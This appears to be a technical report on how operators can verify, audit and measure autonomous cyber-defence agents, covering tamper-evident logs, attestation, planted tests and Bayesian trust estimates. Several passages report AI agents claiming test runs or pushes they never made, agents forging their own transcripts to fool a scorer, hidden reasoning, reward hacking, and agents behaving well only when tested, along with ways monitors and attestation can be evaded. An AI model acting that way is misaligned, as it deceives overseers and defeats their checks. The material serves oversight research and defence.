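| Action and rule | Restored the file from the 06:00 copy. Ended the process. Blocked all traffic from the vehicle management system. Rule 14, version 3, allows this while the vehicle is stationary. |
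| Changed | The file matches the 06:00 copy. Fuel and engine data no longer reach the battle management system. |
| Failed | The process restarted under another name and is still running. |
| Undo | Lifting the block takes under a second. The altered file is in quarantine. |
| Unknown | Whether the process has copied the vehicle's orders. |
| Versions | Agent 2.3.1; detection model of August; malware list of 5 September; rules version 3 |

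A poor report of the same events might read:

> The agent detected suspicious activity on the battle management system, responded according to its rules and contained the threat. Essential functions are normal. No operator action is needed.

This is easier to read and more reassuring, but the hostile process is still running, so the threat is not contained. An operator can't check whether the agent followed its rules without knowing which rule it applied. When the fuel data stops arriving, the operator may suspect a broken sensor or more malware, and has no reason to suspect the agent. The poor report also omits the version of the malware list, which the team would need to decide whether a newer one might help.

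The trouble with the poor report isn't its length. A slightly shorter message would be far more useful:

> I restored the altered radio-routing file and blocked the vehicle management system, so fuel data has stopped. A hostile process is still running. The block is reversible. Details are in record 412.

Operators can compare the times, files and connections in the detailed record with evidence from elsewhere. The agent on the vehicle management system, for instance, should have logged the same connection. They couldn't check "contained the threat" in this way. The detail alone doesn't prove the record is true, since malware that controlled the agent could write one just as detailed.

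### Filtering, and what it hides

Nobody could read a record like this for everything an agent does. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one logged event per second when they estimate their system's running costs. At that rate, an agent logs 86,400 events a day. An operator who spent five seconds on each event would need 120 hours to read one agent's log for one day, and the vehicle has several agents.

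The agent therefore has to send a selection, probably the events it rates as most serious. This can hide a patient intruder whose individual steps all look minor. An intruder who knows the threshold for reporting can also stay below it. Dykstra gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce the number of alerts and may suppress noisy signals that matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues stress that agents usually cause harm through a sequence of actions, and a filter that rates events one at a time may discard most of the sequence.

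Filtering by action also hides decisions not to act. An agent that detects signs of malware and decides to wait produces no action record, so if waiting was a mistake, the operators may find out only from the damage. The agent should therefore record a decision not to act as an action whenever it seriously considered acting.

An operator who receives no reports can't tell whether the day was quiet or the agent's filter was strict. A simple remedy is for the agent to send counts of what it left out, such as 4,000 routine file changes and 12 failed logins. Operators can also ask for a random sample of the discarded events. The command node should choose the sample, so that a compromised agent can't pick harmless entries.

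The full log should stay available and searchable for later investigation. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a malicious instruction in a simulated agent's work, then searched for the record of the rule check on the resulting action. A keyword search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of a dedicated field returned only the correct entry. Separate fields would still help in practice, though the difference would probably be smaller because the researchers devised both the incident and the queries.

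### Output that an operator can act on

The agent should report only what the operator can use to make a decision. In a 2020 article, Kott, Igor Linkov and three other researchers argued that designers should aim for AI that is interpretable and actionable, not merely explainable. They took their approach from decision analysis, which uses formal tools to compare choices under uncertainty. Under this approach, a system would use numbers and graphics to show people how much confidence to place in its recommendations, and would let them examine and test its predictions.

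Suppose the agent explains an alert by listing three features that a process shares with known malware. The list may be correct, but it doesn't tell the operator what to do. In an actionable report, the agent might estimate that there is a 70% chance the process is hostile, that blocking it would mean an hour without fuel data, and that it will probably reach the radio in ten minutes. The operator can weigh these against each other. The team can also check the 70% later by counting how many of the alerts given that estimate turned out to be right.

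Linkov and his co-authors probably went too far in treating this as an alternative to explanation. Suppose the agent's suspicion rests mainly on a network scan that a colleague of the operator ran that morning. The operator could dismiss the alert at once if the agent reported this reason, but not if it reported only the 70% estimate. Operators need to see the estimate and the choices first, with the reasons easy to find.

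### How much agents' own summaries leave out

An agent built on a language model often filters its own work by writing a summary when it finishes a job. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work these summaries mention. They studied coding agents, which write and test software, in 5,851 sessions recorded from real developers. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command.

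The researchers compared each agent's final message with a log that the surrounding software kept and the agent did not write. A language model first split the messages into 20,641 separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to an action in the log. Otherwise, a language model looked for a match. The measure of omission was

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}.$$

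Across 5,115 sessions it averaged 0.906, so the messages referred to about 9% of the actions.

In a second test, a language model read only the final message and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared the list with the log using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missing or extra items. The average over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the "action surface".

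Both figures depend heavily on message length, and neither measures honesty. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. Even "Updated all twelve configuration files" would count as a reference to one action. On the second test, a reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score only 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that no useful summary could be as long as the log. A short message can score low on both measures and still contain what matters.

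The content of the claims is more worrying. About a third described outcomes. One agent reported that all tests passed, although its log contained no test run. Another reported sending its changes to a remote server, but had never run the command to do so. Other claims, such as one about posting a review comment, matched the log.

The study can't establish how common unsupported claims are. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36, but the language model had judged 66 to be supported. They give the model's overall figure of 35% unsupported claims only as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it.

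They also compared the messages with the plans agents had stated earlier. When an agent departed from its plan, its final message tended to resemble the plan more than the log. The correlation was 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Part of this may come from the method, because the researchers classified plans and messages by their wording but actions by the tool and command. A text search could therefore count as reading in the plan and the message but as running a command in the log.

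Omissions in a summary were not a useful sign of trouble, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The percentages don't carry over to cyber-defence. The study covered only coding agents, 83% of the sessions used a single product, and nobody had asked these agents for a complete account. An ordinary program that fills in a fixed form after every action would omit far less. No one was trying to corrupt the summaries either, whereas malware on a vehicle might.

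Defensive agents could well make outcome claims without evidence too, because a language model can write "threat contained" as easily as "all tests pass". An agent should therefore have to name the check that established each outcome it reports. For "contained", this might be a scan of running processes at 10:45. If there is no such check, the agent should write "not verified". If reports do drift towards the plan, this would matter after an unusual incident, when a summary might describe the standard response even though the agent had improvised.

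### An approve button beside a summary

Dykstra, of the American defence research company RTX BBN Technologies, doubts that anyone will ever fully understand systems like these. The proposal is for "accountable partial understanding", in which people know which part of a system they understand, on what evidence, and who answers for what they don't. Dykstra sets six conditions, which are easiest to follow with the sample record:

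- **Scope and assumptions:** the record states what its conclusion depends on, such as the absence of a maintenance session.
- **Inspectable evidence:** an analyst can open the altered file without relying on the agent's description.
- **Responsibility:** a particular person or role approved rule 14 and answers for it.
- **Visible unknowns:** the record admits that the process may have copied the orders.
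- **Actionability:** the operator can lift the block, and knows how.
- **Maintenance over time:** if the team finds an error in the malware list, it reviews the conclusions that relied on it.

By this standard the sample record is incomplete, because it doesn't name anyone responsible for rule 14.

Dykstra gives the example of an operator supervising a cyber-defence agent in a security operations centre. The agent presents an "approve" button beside a summary it has generated, but does not show the evidence or the alternatives. The operator is also under time pressure. Dykstra calls this operator a "liability sink", someone who bears responsibility for a decision without being in a position to make it.

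The click may not even prove that anyone approved the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm which states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy, because the log shows only that someone's account registered a click. For a cyber-defence agent, the approval should name the exact action and target, and a system that the agent doesn't control should record it.

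Evidence takes time to read. An operator with ten seconds can't inspect an altered file, so adding it to the screen may only make the approval look better informed. Dykstra partly addresses this by showing different people different information. The operator sees what the agent is doing now, whether it is within its authority and how to stop it, while incident responders and auditors get the detail later. If the operator has only ten seconds, a rule that people approved in advance is probably better than a hurried approval.

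Dykstra proposes a framework but reports no experiment with it. The suggested measures include how many of the claims behind an action can be traced to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person, and how quickly a system detects that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. A team could measure both, but neither would show whether its operators make better decisions.

Dykstra also insists that an agent should not control the evidence about its own actions, however good its reports are. This is a reason to protect the log from the agent as well as from intruders.

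### Logs that reveal tampering

Kang and colleagues' SecODD scheme requires a log that the agent cannot rewrite unnoticed. The usual technique relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system works as follows:

1. A recorder writes each event in a fixed format, so that the same event always produces the same data.
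2. It includes in each entry the hash of the entry before. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 51.
3. After every 100 entries, it combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root, $M_t$.
4. It hashes the root together with the result for the previous batch, $R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap.
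5. It sends $R_t$, which is only 32 bytes long, to a place outside the agent's control.
6. An investigator later recomputes the hashes from the log and compares the result with the outside copy.

The tree lets an investigator check one entry without the rest of the log. For a batch of 100, this takes about seven hashes. The saving grows with the size of the log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes.

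Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the last entry, which has no entry after it. With the tree, the system detected them all. Only the outside copy detected a fork, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of the log to show to different people.

These percentages understate the importance of the outside copy. Malware that controls the recorder can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, so that the log looks intact, but it can't change a hash that has already left the vehicle. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the hashes on a public blockchain, for organisations that have no third party they all trust. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a military team could use its command node. Malware can still rewrite anything logged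 since the last hash left the vehicle, and after a complete takeover nobody can trust new entries.

#### A sealed log can still be wrong

Hashes protect what is in the log, but they can't show that the agent recorded everything or recorded it truthfully. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the language model, calls tools for it and writes the log. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it falsify 28 records as it wrote them. In half of the records it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The hash chain passed all 28 as intact.

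They also kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the traffic to and from the model and every process and file change. Checking each log against the other exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, with rules fixed in advance, the same comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

An operations team can't make up for a missing second log by having someone study the first carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the language model that was best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

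Zhao explains why the second log matters by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent obeyed its rules throughout. In the other, it took the same actions plus one that broke a rule, and it left that one out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so an auditor with no other evidence cannot tell which history is true. Zhao proposes that auditors return one of three verdicts on a claim such as "the agent never exceeded its authority": supported, contradicted or undecidable. One proven violation contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires independent evidence that no action went unrecorded.

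A separate recorder on the vehicle's internal network could keep a second log of the agent's messages and its changes to other computers, but it would miss changes inside the agent's own computer. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness can't reach the outside log. If both logs were on the same computer, malware with full control of it could break that assumption. Remote attestation, in which a device sends signed proof of the software it is running, could help show that the recorder is intact.

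### A true report that leaves the question open

Suppose that the operators receive this report:

> At 10:42 a configuration file on the battle management system changed outside a maintenance period. The agent isolated the system at 10:53 under rule 14. No further changes have occurred. The radio has stayed in service.

Every sentence is true and matches an independent log. The agent may have spent eleven minutes establishing that the change was hostile, then isolated the system just before the malware reached the radio. But the malware may equally have copied the vehicle's orders by 10:45 and deleted itself, in which case isolating the system only cut off the vehicle's status reports.

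The record would be more useful if it also showed what the agent did during the eleven minutes, which options it rejected and what the isolation disrupted. Such gaps can occur without any attempt to mislead. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped rejected replies from the model in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. The records contained nothing false and gave no sign that anything was missing.

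Even a complete log can't show what would have happened if the agent had waited, or had blocked one connection instead of isolating the whole system. An operator would read "No further changes have occurred" whether the isolation worked or there was nothing left to stop.

The agent could narrow this down by recording a prediction before it acts, for example that the malware will try to reach the radio within ten minutes and that the isolation will stop it. If the network recorder then shows a dozen failed attempts, the isolation probably helped. If it shows none, the malware may be gone or waiting. The prediction, or at least its hash, has to leave the vehicle before the result is known, or a compromised agent could write the prediction afterwards to match the result.

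A good result wouldn't prove that the agent chose well, since it may have been lucky. Operators have to judge the decision by what the agent could have known at 10:53. They also need to have agreed on how much status data they would give up to protect the radio. Otherwise, two operators could read the same complete and truthful record and reach opposite conclusions.

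## Inferring whether the agent is trustworthy

Operators can argue about a decision from the agent's record only if they have reason to believe the record. Kott gives one example of trustworthiness, which is that the agent does not deceive other friendly agents or its operators. An agent could meet that standard and still be unsafe to rely on, so it helps to split the judgement into four questions:

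- **Identity:** is this the right agent, and not something else using its name?
- **Integrity:** is its software the software that the team approved?
- **Honesty:** do its reports match what it observed and did?
- **Obedience:** does it keep to its orders and rules?

An agent can fail on any one of these and pass on the other three. If technicians swap the computers of two vehicles, the command node receives accurate reports from a healthy agent that follows its rules but is on the wrong vehicle. If they leave a test version of the agent installed, it may work normally although nobody has approved it. An agent built on a language model can report that it contained a threat without having checked, even if nobody has tampered with it, as some coding agents reported running tests that they never ran. An agent may also break its rules by isolating the steering controller of a moving vehicle,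 then report accurately what it did.

Obedience is the hardest of the four to judge because orders need interpreting. Dykstra gives the example of an agent ordered to "contain suspicious hosts". If the agent treats only a few indicators as suspicious, an attacker can avoid those indicators while the agent follows its orders as it understands them. Operators can judge obedience more reliably against a specific rule, such as never isolating the steering controller while the vehicle is moving.

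An agent that passes all four questions may still be ineffective, for instance because its malware list is out of date. Conversely, malware that has taken over an agent may use it to remove a rival's malware, which leaves the vehicle better defended for a while. Operators who take every missed attack as a sign that an agent is untrustworthy will replace agents that only needed a newer list.

### Remote attestation, step by step

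Remote attestation is a device's signed proof of what software it is running, and it bears on identity and integrity. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common vocabulary for it. The document represents the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force but is not a formal standard. It describes three roles. The attester, here a computer on the vehicle, produces the evidence. The verifier, perhaps a program at the command node, judges the evidence. The relying party, here the operators, uses the verdict to decide how far to trust the device.

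1. **Hardware root of trust.** The vehicle's computer contains a component that malware can't rewrite. Kott and colleagues want every AICA agent to have one, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and keeps a private signing key. Attestation can't establish that the chip itself is sound, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer to vouch for it.
2. **Measurement at start-up.** Code in read-only memory takes a hash of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can measure the agent. The chip combines each measurement $m$ with the value already in a register, $r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \parallel m)$, so a program that starts later can't erase the measurement of an earlier one.
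3. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce.
4. **Signed evidence.** The chip signs the register values together with the nonce. An attacker can't get away with replaying last week's evidence, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
5. **Verdict.** The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with the hashes of approved software, and sends the operators a signed result.

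A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a sound agent will also fail verification if the team updates it but forgets to add the new version to the verifier's list.

The signature identifies a computer as long as the key is known to belong to that computer. Without that link, an infected computer could forward the challenge to a healthy one and return the healthy computer's answer. Kott and colleagues also worry about a Sybil attack, in which an enemy introduces agents with fake identities to influence the real agents' decisions. An enemy agent could run an exact copy of the approved software and produce the right measurements, but it would lack a recognised key. A genuine key identifies only the chip, so the team also needs a record of which vehicle each chip is in to notice the swapped computers.

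The nonce shows that the chip signed the evidence recently, but the measurements may be much older. A vehicle that started three weeks ago can send a fresh signature on three-week-old measurements. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a device's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

#### Grading the result

The verdict can be more detailed than a pass or a fail. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight separate judgements, called trustworthiness claims. This is a draft from May 2026, so the details may change.

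| Claim | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|
| Instance identity | Whether it recognises this particular device and knows of no compromise |
| Hardware | Whether the hardware and its built-in software are genuine |
| Executables | Whether the programs in memory are approved |
| File system | Whether chosen directories contain only approved files |
| Configuration | Whether the settings expose known weaknesses |
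| Runtime opacity | Whether other software on the machine can see into the device's working memory |
| Storage opacity | Whether the device encrypts the secrets it stores |
| Sourced data | Whether the data it uses comes from devices that passed their own checks |

The verifier places each claim in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (the evidence counts against the device) or none. If more than one applies, it must choose the worst.

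Grading each claim separately is more useful to an operator than a single verdict. A warning about configuration may call for a changed setting, while a contraindicated program in memory suggests an intruder. But a device can get an affirming grade for its executables either because it has loaded only approved software during and after start-up, or because it did so during start-up and nobody has checked since. Voit and colleagues suggest that a simple policy might require every claim to be affirming, which would treat the two cases as equal. A team running a cyber-defence agent should require checks that continue after start-up.

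None of the eight claims covers honesty or obedience, so an agent could earn the top grade on all of them and still break its rules.

### Compromise after start-up

In the attack on the vehicle, the malware reached it after the agents had started, so the measurements from that morning's start-up would be the same whether or not the malware took over an agent. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM measures software only at start-up, and they call for new techniques to check each of the agent's components while the agent is running.

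Hashing the agent's code again every few minutes would catch malware that rewrites it, but some attacks don't change the code. A running program keeps a list in memory of the places it must return to after finishing each subtask. An attacker who can overwrite that list can run pieces of the program's own code in a different order, a technique known as return-oriented programming. For example, if the agent's code for isolating a computer comes after a check that the vehicle is stationary, the attacker can make the program skip the check. The hash would still match that of the approved version because the code is the same.

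Control-flow attestation can expose this because it records the route a program takes through its code. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) describes how it works. While the program runs, the root of trust logs every jump, call and return. It then signs the log with the verifier's challenge and a measurement of the code, and the verifier checks whether the program should ever take that route. In the example, the log would show that the isolation happened without the check.

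Malware that controls the device may block the log from being sent. The operators then know that something is wrong but not how the attacker got in. A stricter scheme, control-flow auditing, prevents this. Protected hardware interrupts the program, sends the log and keeps control of the processor until the verifier confirms the log has arrived. If the log shows an attack, the verifier can order a reset, a shutdown or a software update.

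The drawback is that the program cannot work while the hardware waits. Lengert and colleagues reduce the delay by splitting the log's storage in half, so that the program can fill one half while the hardware sends the other. If both halves fill up before the verifier answers, the program still has to stop. Stopping makes sense for a factory sensor, but on AICA's battlefield an enemy could stop the agent by jamming the radio. A military version would therefore have to let the agent continue after a time limit and accept a gap in the evidence.

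The technique is also not yet ready to protect a large agent. Lengert and colleagues built their prototype for very small processors that run at 1 to 16 megahertz, and do not consider physical attacks. Many earlier designs needed custom hardware. *RunPBA* (2025) avoids this by using security features that manufacturers already build into some microcontrollers, and *HPCCFA* (2026) uses the performance counters in existing processors to trace programs inside protected areas of memory.

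*HPCCFA* also identifies a weakness in schemes that learn the permitted routes by watching harmless runs. The verifier will flag any legitimate route that didn't occur in those runs as an attack. Cyber-defence agents seem especially prone to this because they use their rarest code during unusual events, when a false alarm would do the most damage.

Control-flow attestation reveals little about a language model's judgement. The model runs much the same instructions whether it decides to block an intruder or let one in, because the decision depends on the numbers it is processing. An attacker can therefore mislead the model with a false instruction hidden in a log file without changing the program's control flow.

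### Evidence from behaviour

To judge honesty and obedience, operators have to compare what the agent does with what it reports and what its orders allow.

The agent's **track record** is the obvious place to start, provided that operators compile it from independent evidence. Suppose that every action has the same chance $p$ of breaking a rule. The chance of $n$ actions without a breach is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300 clean actions, a breach rate of 1% is still just about plausible. This estimate holds only for similar actions by an unchanged agent. If malware took over the agent yesterday, its earlier record would still be clean, but the estimate would no longer apply.

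A **planted test** is a harmless event that the operators arrange and to which they know the right response. They might alter an unimportant file outside a maintenance period and see whether the agent reports it. If it doesn't, it may be dishonest, or it may have missed the change, which is a matter of effectiveness. A better test of honesty uses something the agent must have noticed, such as a change to a file that it is known to check every minute. To test obedience, the operators could leave a working password for a system that the agent has no orders to enter, and see whether the agent uses it.

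The agent shouldn't choose or mark these tests, for the same reason that it shouldn't control its own log. Operators should stage attacks while the vehicle is parked, because an agent that mistakes a staged attack for a real one may isolate a computer.

**Cross-checks** compare the agent's account with other sensors. Because an agent may supply deliberately misleading observations, Kott and colleagues want the command node to compare what it receives with other sources across the network and to examine the properties of the data as well as its content. When the agents have no contact with the command node, they should profile one another's normal activity and investigate departures from it. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they use the same sensor or malware list, because they will make the same mistakes.

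Kott and colleagues also suggest **reputation scores** based on how others have seen an agent behave. A simple score for an agent with $g$ good reports and $b$ bad ones is

$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

An agent with 98 good reports and no bad ones scores 0.99. If malware then takes over the agent and the operators detect ten false reports from it, its score falls only to 0.90. Giving recent reports more weight would make the score react faster, but an attacker can still behave well for months to build up a high score. Fake agents can also vouch for one another, so operators can't rely much on a score unless they have established the identity of every agent that contributes to it.

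### Combining the evidence

These checks vary in strength and sometimes conflict. Bayes' rule gives operators a way to combine them. Let $C$ mean that an enemy controls the agent, $S$ that the agent is sound, and $E$ a new piece of evidence. In its odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid S)}.$$

The odds that an agent is compromised, after seeing the evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often the evidence appears with compromised agents divided by how often it appears with sound ones.

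In an example with invented numbers, the operators initially think there is a 2% chance that the agent is compromised. Sound agents pass attestation 99% of the time, while compromised agents pass 30% of the time because some attacks leave the measured software unchanged. The agent passes attestation but then fails a planted test, which 5% of sound agents and 60% of compromised agents fail.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of compromise | Chance of compromise |
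|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Passes attestation | 0.30 / 0.99 ≈ 0.303 | about 1 to 162 | about 0.6% |
| Fails the planted test | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | about 1 to 13.5 | about 7% |

Although the failed test multiplies the odds of compromise by 12, the agent is still probably sound. A 7% chance of compromise may be too low to justify removing the agent in the middle of an attack, but it is high enough to justify another check. If the agent had failed attestation at the outset, the chance of compromise would have risen from 2% to about 59%. Roughly four in ten such failures would be false alarms, from causes such as the forgotten update to the verifier's list.

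The result depends heavily on the share of compromised agents that pass attestation, which is the number the operators know least well. They can estimate it by attacking their own agents, but a real enemy may have better methods. If 90% of compromised agents pass instead of 30%, a pass lowers the chance of compromise only from 2% to 1.8%, and the failed test then raises it to about 18%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the checks are independent given the agent's true condition. Compromised agents that pass attestation must fail the planted test as often as other compromised agents do, and likewise for sound agents. An adversary has an incentive to break this assumption, and one skilled enough to fool attestation has probably also designed the malware to recognise tests. If compromised agents that pass attestation fail the planted test only 10% of the time, the ratio for a failure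 is 2 instead of 12, and the chance of compromise rises only to about 1.2%.

Operators can partly protect themselves by choosing checks that an attacker would have to defeat separately. A signing chip on the vehicle's computer and a network sensor on different hardware make a better pair than two tests that both depend on the agent's own log.

### Reading what a language model computes

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Another program can check this text for signs of trouble, but the agents can tamper with it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the investigation into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR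 evaluated contained successful forgeries, all on a small scale. OpenAI still concluded that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A model may also leave its reasoning out of the text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into inspecting a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

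One way to do this is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and that probes can detect it as it happens. A defensive agent might cheat similarly by closing alerts it hasn't investigated. A probe could warn operators about this even if the agent's written report looked perfect, though a probe trained on other kinds of cheating might miss it.

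As of December 2026, a probe or similar tool can add evidence about whether an agent is honest but can't settle the question. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Operators could include a probe's alarm as evidence in Bayes' rule once they know how often the alarm goes off for honest agents.

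Probes also need access to the model's activations, which a team that rents its model over the internet usually won't have. The isolated vehicle would have to run the probe on board, alongside the model. Malware with full control of the computer running both could feed the probe harmless activations it had recorded earlier, so attestation would have to cover the probe as well as the agent.

### Intact code, poisoned knowledge

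An agent's decisions depend as much on its knowledge as on its code. That knowledge includes lists of malware, patterns it has learned and notes on past incidents. Suppose an enemy adds an entry that marks the enemy's remote-control program as an approved maintenance tool. The agent is still the right one, and its software is intact. It honestly reports that it found an approved program, and it obeys the rule to leave approved programs alone. All four questions therefore get favourable answers, even though the enemy controls the vehicle.

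AICA agents are vulnerable to manipulation because they learn from one another. Kott and colleagues warn that an enemy could take over one agent and use it to share information that leaves the others more exposed. They cite research in which malicious participants in a shared learning scheme influenced what the common model learned. Dykstra describes a simpler attack that corrupts the incident notes an agent consults when planning.

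The question about integrity should therefore cover knowledge as well as software. The team can hash the knowledge it loads before a mission and check it as it checks code. The check will expose later changes but not an entry that was already false when the team approved it, because attestation only shows that the agent has the approved version.

Knowledge that the agent picks up during a mission has no approved version to compare it with, but the agent can record the source, time and evidence for each entry. The sourced-data claim that Voit and colleagues propose would help, because it is affirming only if all the essential data comes from devices that have themselves passed appraisal. It would expose an entry from an agent already known to be compromised, but not one from a healthy sensor that the enemy had tricked.

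Planted tests will probably miss the false entry too, unless one of them involves the enemy's program. Cross-checks between agents will probably also miss it if they all share the entry. The operators could instead run a copy of the agent on recorded incidents, once with its recently learned entries and once without, and examine any decisions that change. If the agent judges a program hostile without a certain entry but approves it with that entry, someone should find out who supplied the entry. Checking every entry this way would take a long time, so it makes sense to start with those about what to ignore.

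When operators discover that an agent has been compromised, they also need to trace the information it passed to other agents, because reinstalling its software won't remove false entries that those agents have already copied.

### An agent that behaves well only when tested

Malware may recognise a planted test and let the agent pass it. Even without malware, a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In either case, more tests of the same kind add much less evidence that the agent is trustworthy than operators might expect.

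In the worked example, the chance of compromise is about 0.6% after the agent passes attestation. If it then passes ten planted tests in a row, and a compromised agent would pass each test independently with a probability of 40%, the chance falls to about one in a million. But the 40% pass rate may instead arise because four in ten compromised agents recognise and pass every test, while the rest always fail. In that case, ten passes lower the chance only to about 0.4%, whereas a single pass would lower it to about 0.3%. Ten passes are slightly less reassuring than one because a sound agent, which fails 5% of tests, would fail at least one of the ten about 40% of the time.

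An agent has more difficulty recognising tests that closely resemble ordinary work, such as a replay of a real incident with the names and times changed. Operators can also check a random sample of its real work against independent logs, provided they choose the sample after the work is done. Neither method requires operators to watch the agent constantly, but both can catch only misconduct that happens often enough to turn up in a sample.

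Henry argues that an agent that behaves differently when observed defeats testing but doesn't obviously defeat attempts to read its internal activity. This is a good reason to develop probes, but engineers usually need examples of bad behaviour to train one, and an agent that misbehaves only outside tests gives them few. They might do better to look for signs that the agent thinks it is being tested, and to discount any test where those signs appear.

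Some agents could escape all the behavioural checks. If malware obeys every order until the day of a particular battle, its record until then may be exactly what a sound agent would have produced. The likelihood ratio of that record is then 1, so even years of good conduct do not change the odds that the agent is compromised. The operators can still limit what the agent can do on that day.

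## Measuring whether the agent is effective

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm it might cause but may also reduce the good it does, so operators need to measure that good. Measuring effectiveness means comparing how the system fares with and without the agent, but operators can observe only one of the two for any given attack. If a vehicle arrives two hours late after an attack, the agent may have saved it from destruction, or the agent's precautions may have caused the delay.

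The team has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. It can stage the same attack many times on similar systems, with and without the agent, or choose at random which vehicles carry the agent. Comparing this year's losses with last year's gives much weaker evidence, because the enemy may have changed too.

### Why counts of blocked attacks mislead

The number of blocked attacks is easy to collect, but it rises when attackers are busier, when the agent counts one intruder's forty connection attempts as forty attacks, or when the agent blocks harmless programs. An agent that removes an intruder at the first step may record one block, while a slower agent records dozens against the same intruder.

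A block or a repair may also achieve little. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 fifteen-minute matches in which two teams of AI agents defended identical computers and attacked each other's. That gave 46 defences to score:

- In 25 of them (54.3%), the defending agent fixed at least one weakness.
- In 11 (23.9%), it did so and the computer's services also stayed fully available.
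- In 7 (15.2%), the opponent also never got in.

The same agents therefore look good or poor depending on the definition of success. Even the strictest count slightly overstates their performance, because it includes matches in which the attacker never found an opening that the defender had to close.

Fixes also have to work against an attacker who adapts. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which an AI defender changed a program's source code and an AI attacker then tried again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of these, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the fix and got around it. If effectiveness were measured by counting repairs, this fix would have counted as a success. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't 117 independent trials.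 Also, an attacker on a vehicle may not be able to read the repaired code.

### Five more useful measures

| Measure | What operators calculate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the attacker's first action to the agent's first correct alert | The average leaves out attacks that the agent never detected |
| Time to recover | Time from the first loss of function until function returns to an agreed level | The service may be back while the malware is still there |
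| False alarms | Alarms with no attack behind them, per day and as a share of all alarms | An agent that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score |
| Harm done by the agent | Function lost through its own blocks, shutdowns and deletions | Operators may blame the attacker for the loss |
| Share of function kept | Area under the performance curve during a mission, divided by the area at full function | A weak attacker makes any agent look good |

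Average detection time leaves out the attacks an agent misses. If an agent detects eight of ten staged attacks after one minute each, its average is one minute, the same as that of an agent that detects all ten in one minute each. It is better to report that the agent detected eight of ten attacks within a minute. The start time of each attack has to come from the people who staged it or from independent logs, since the agent can't date an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

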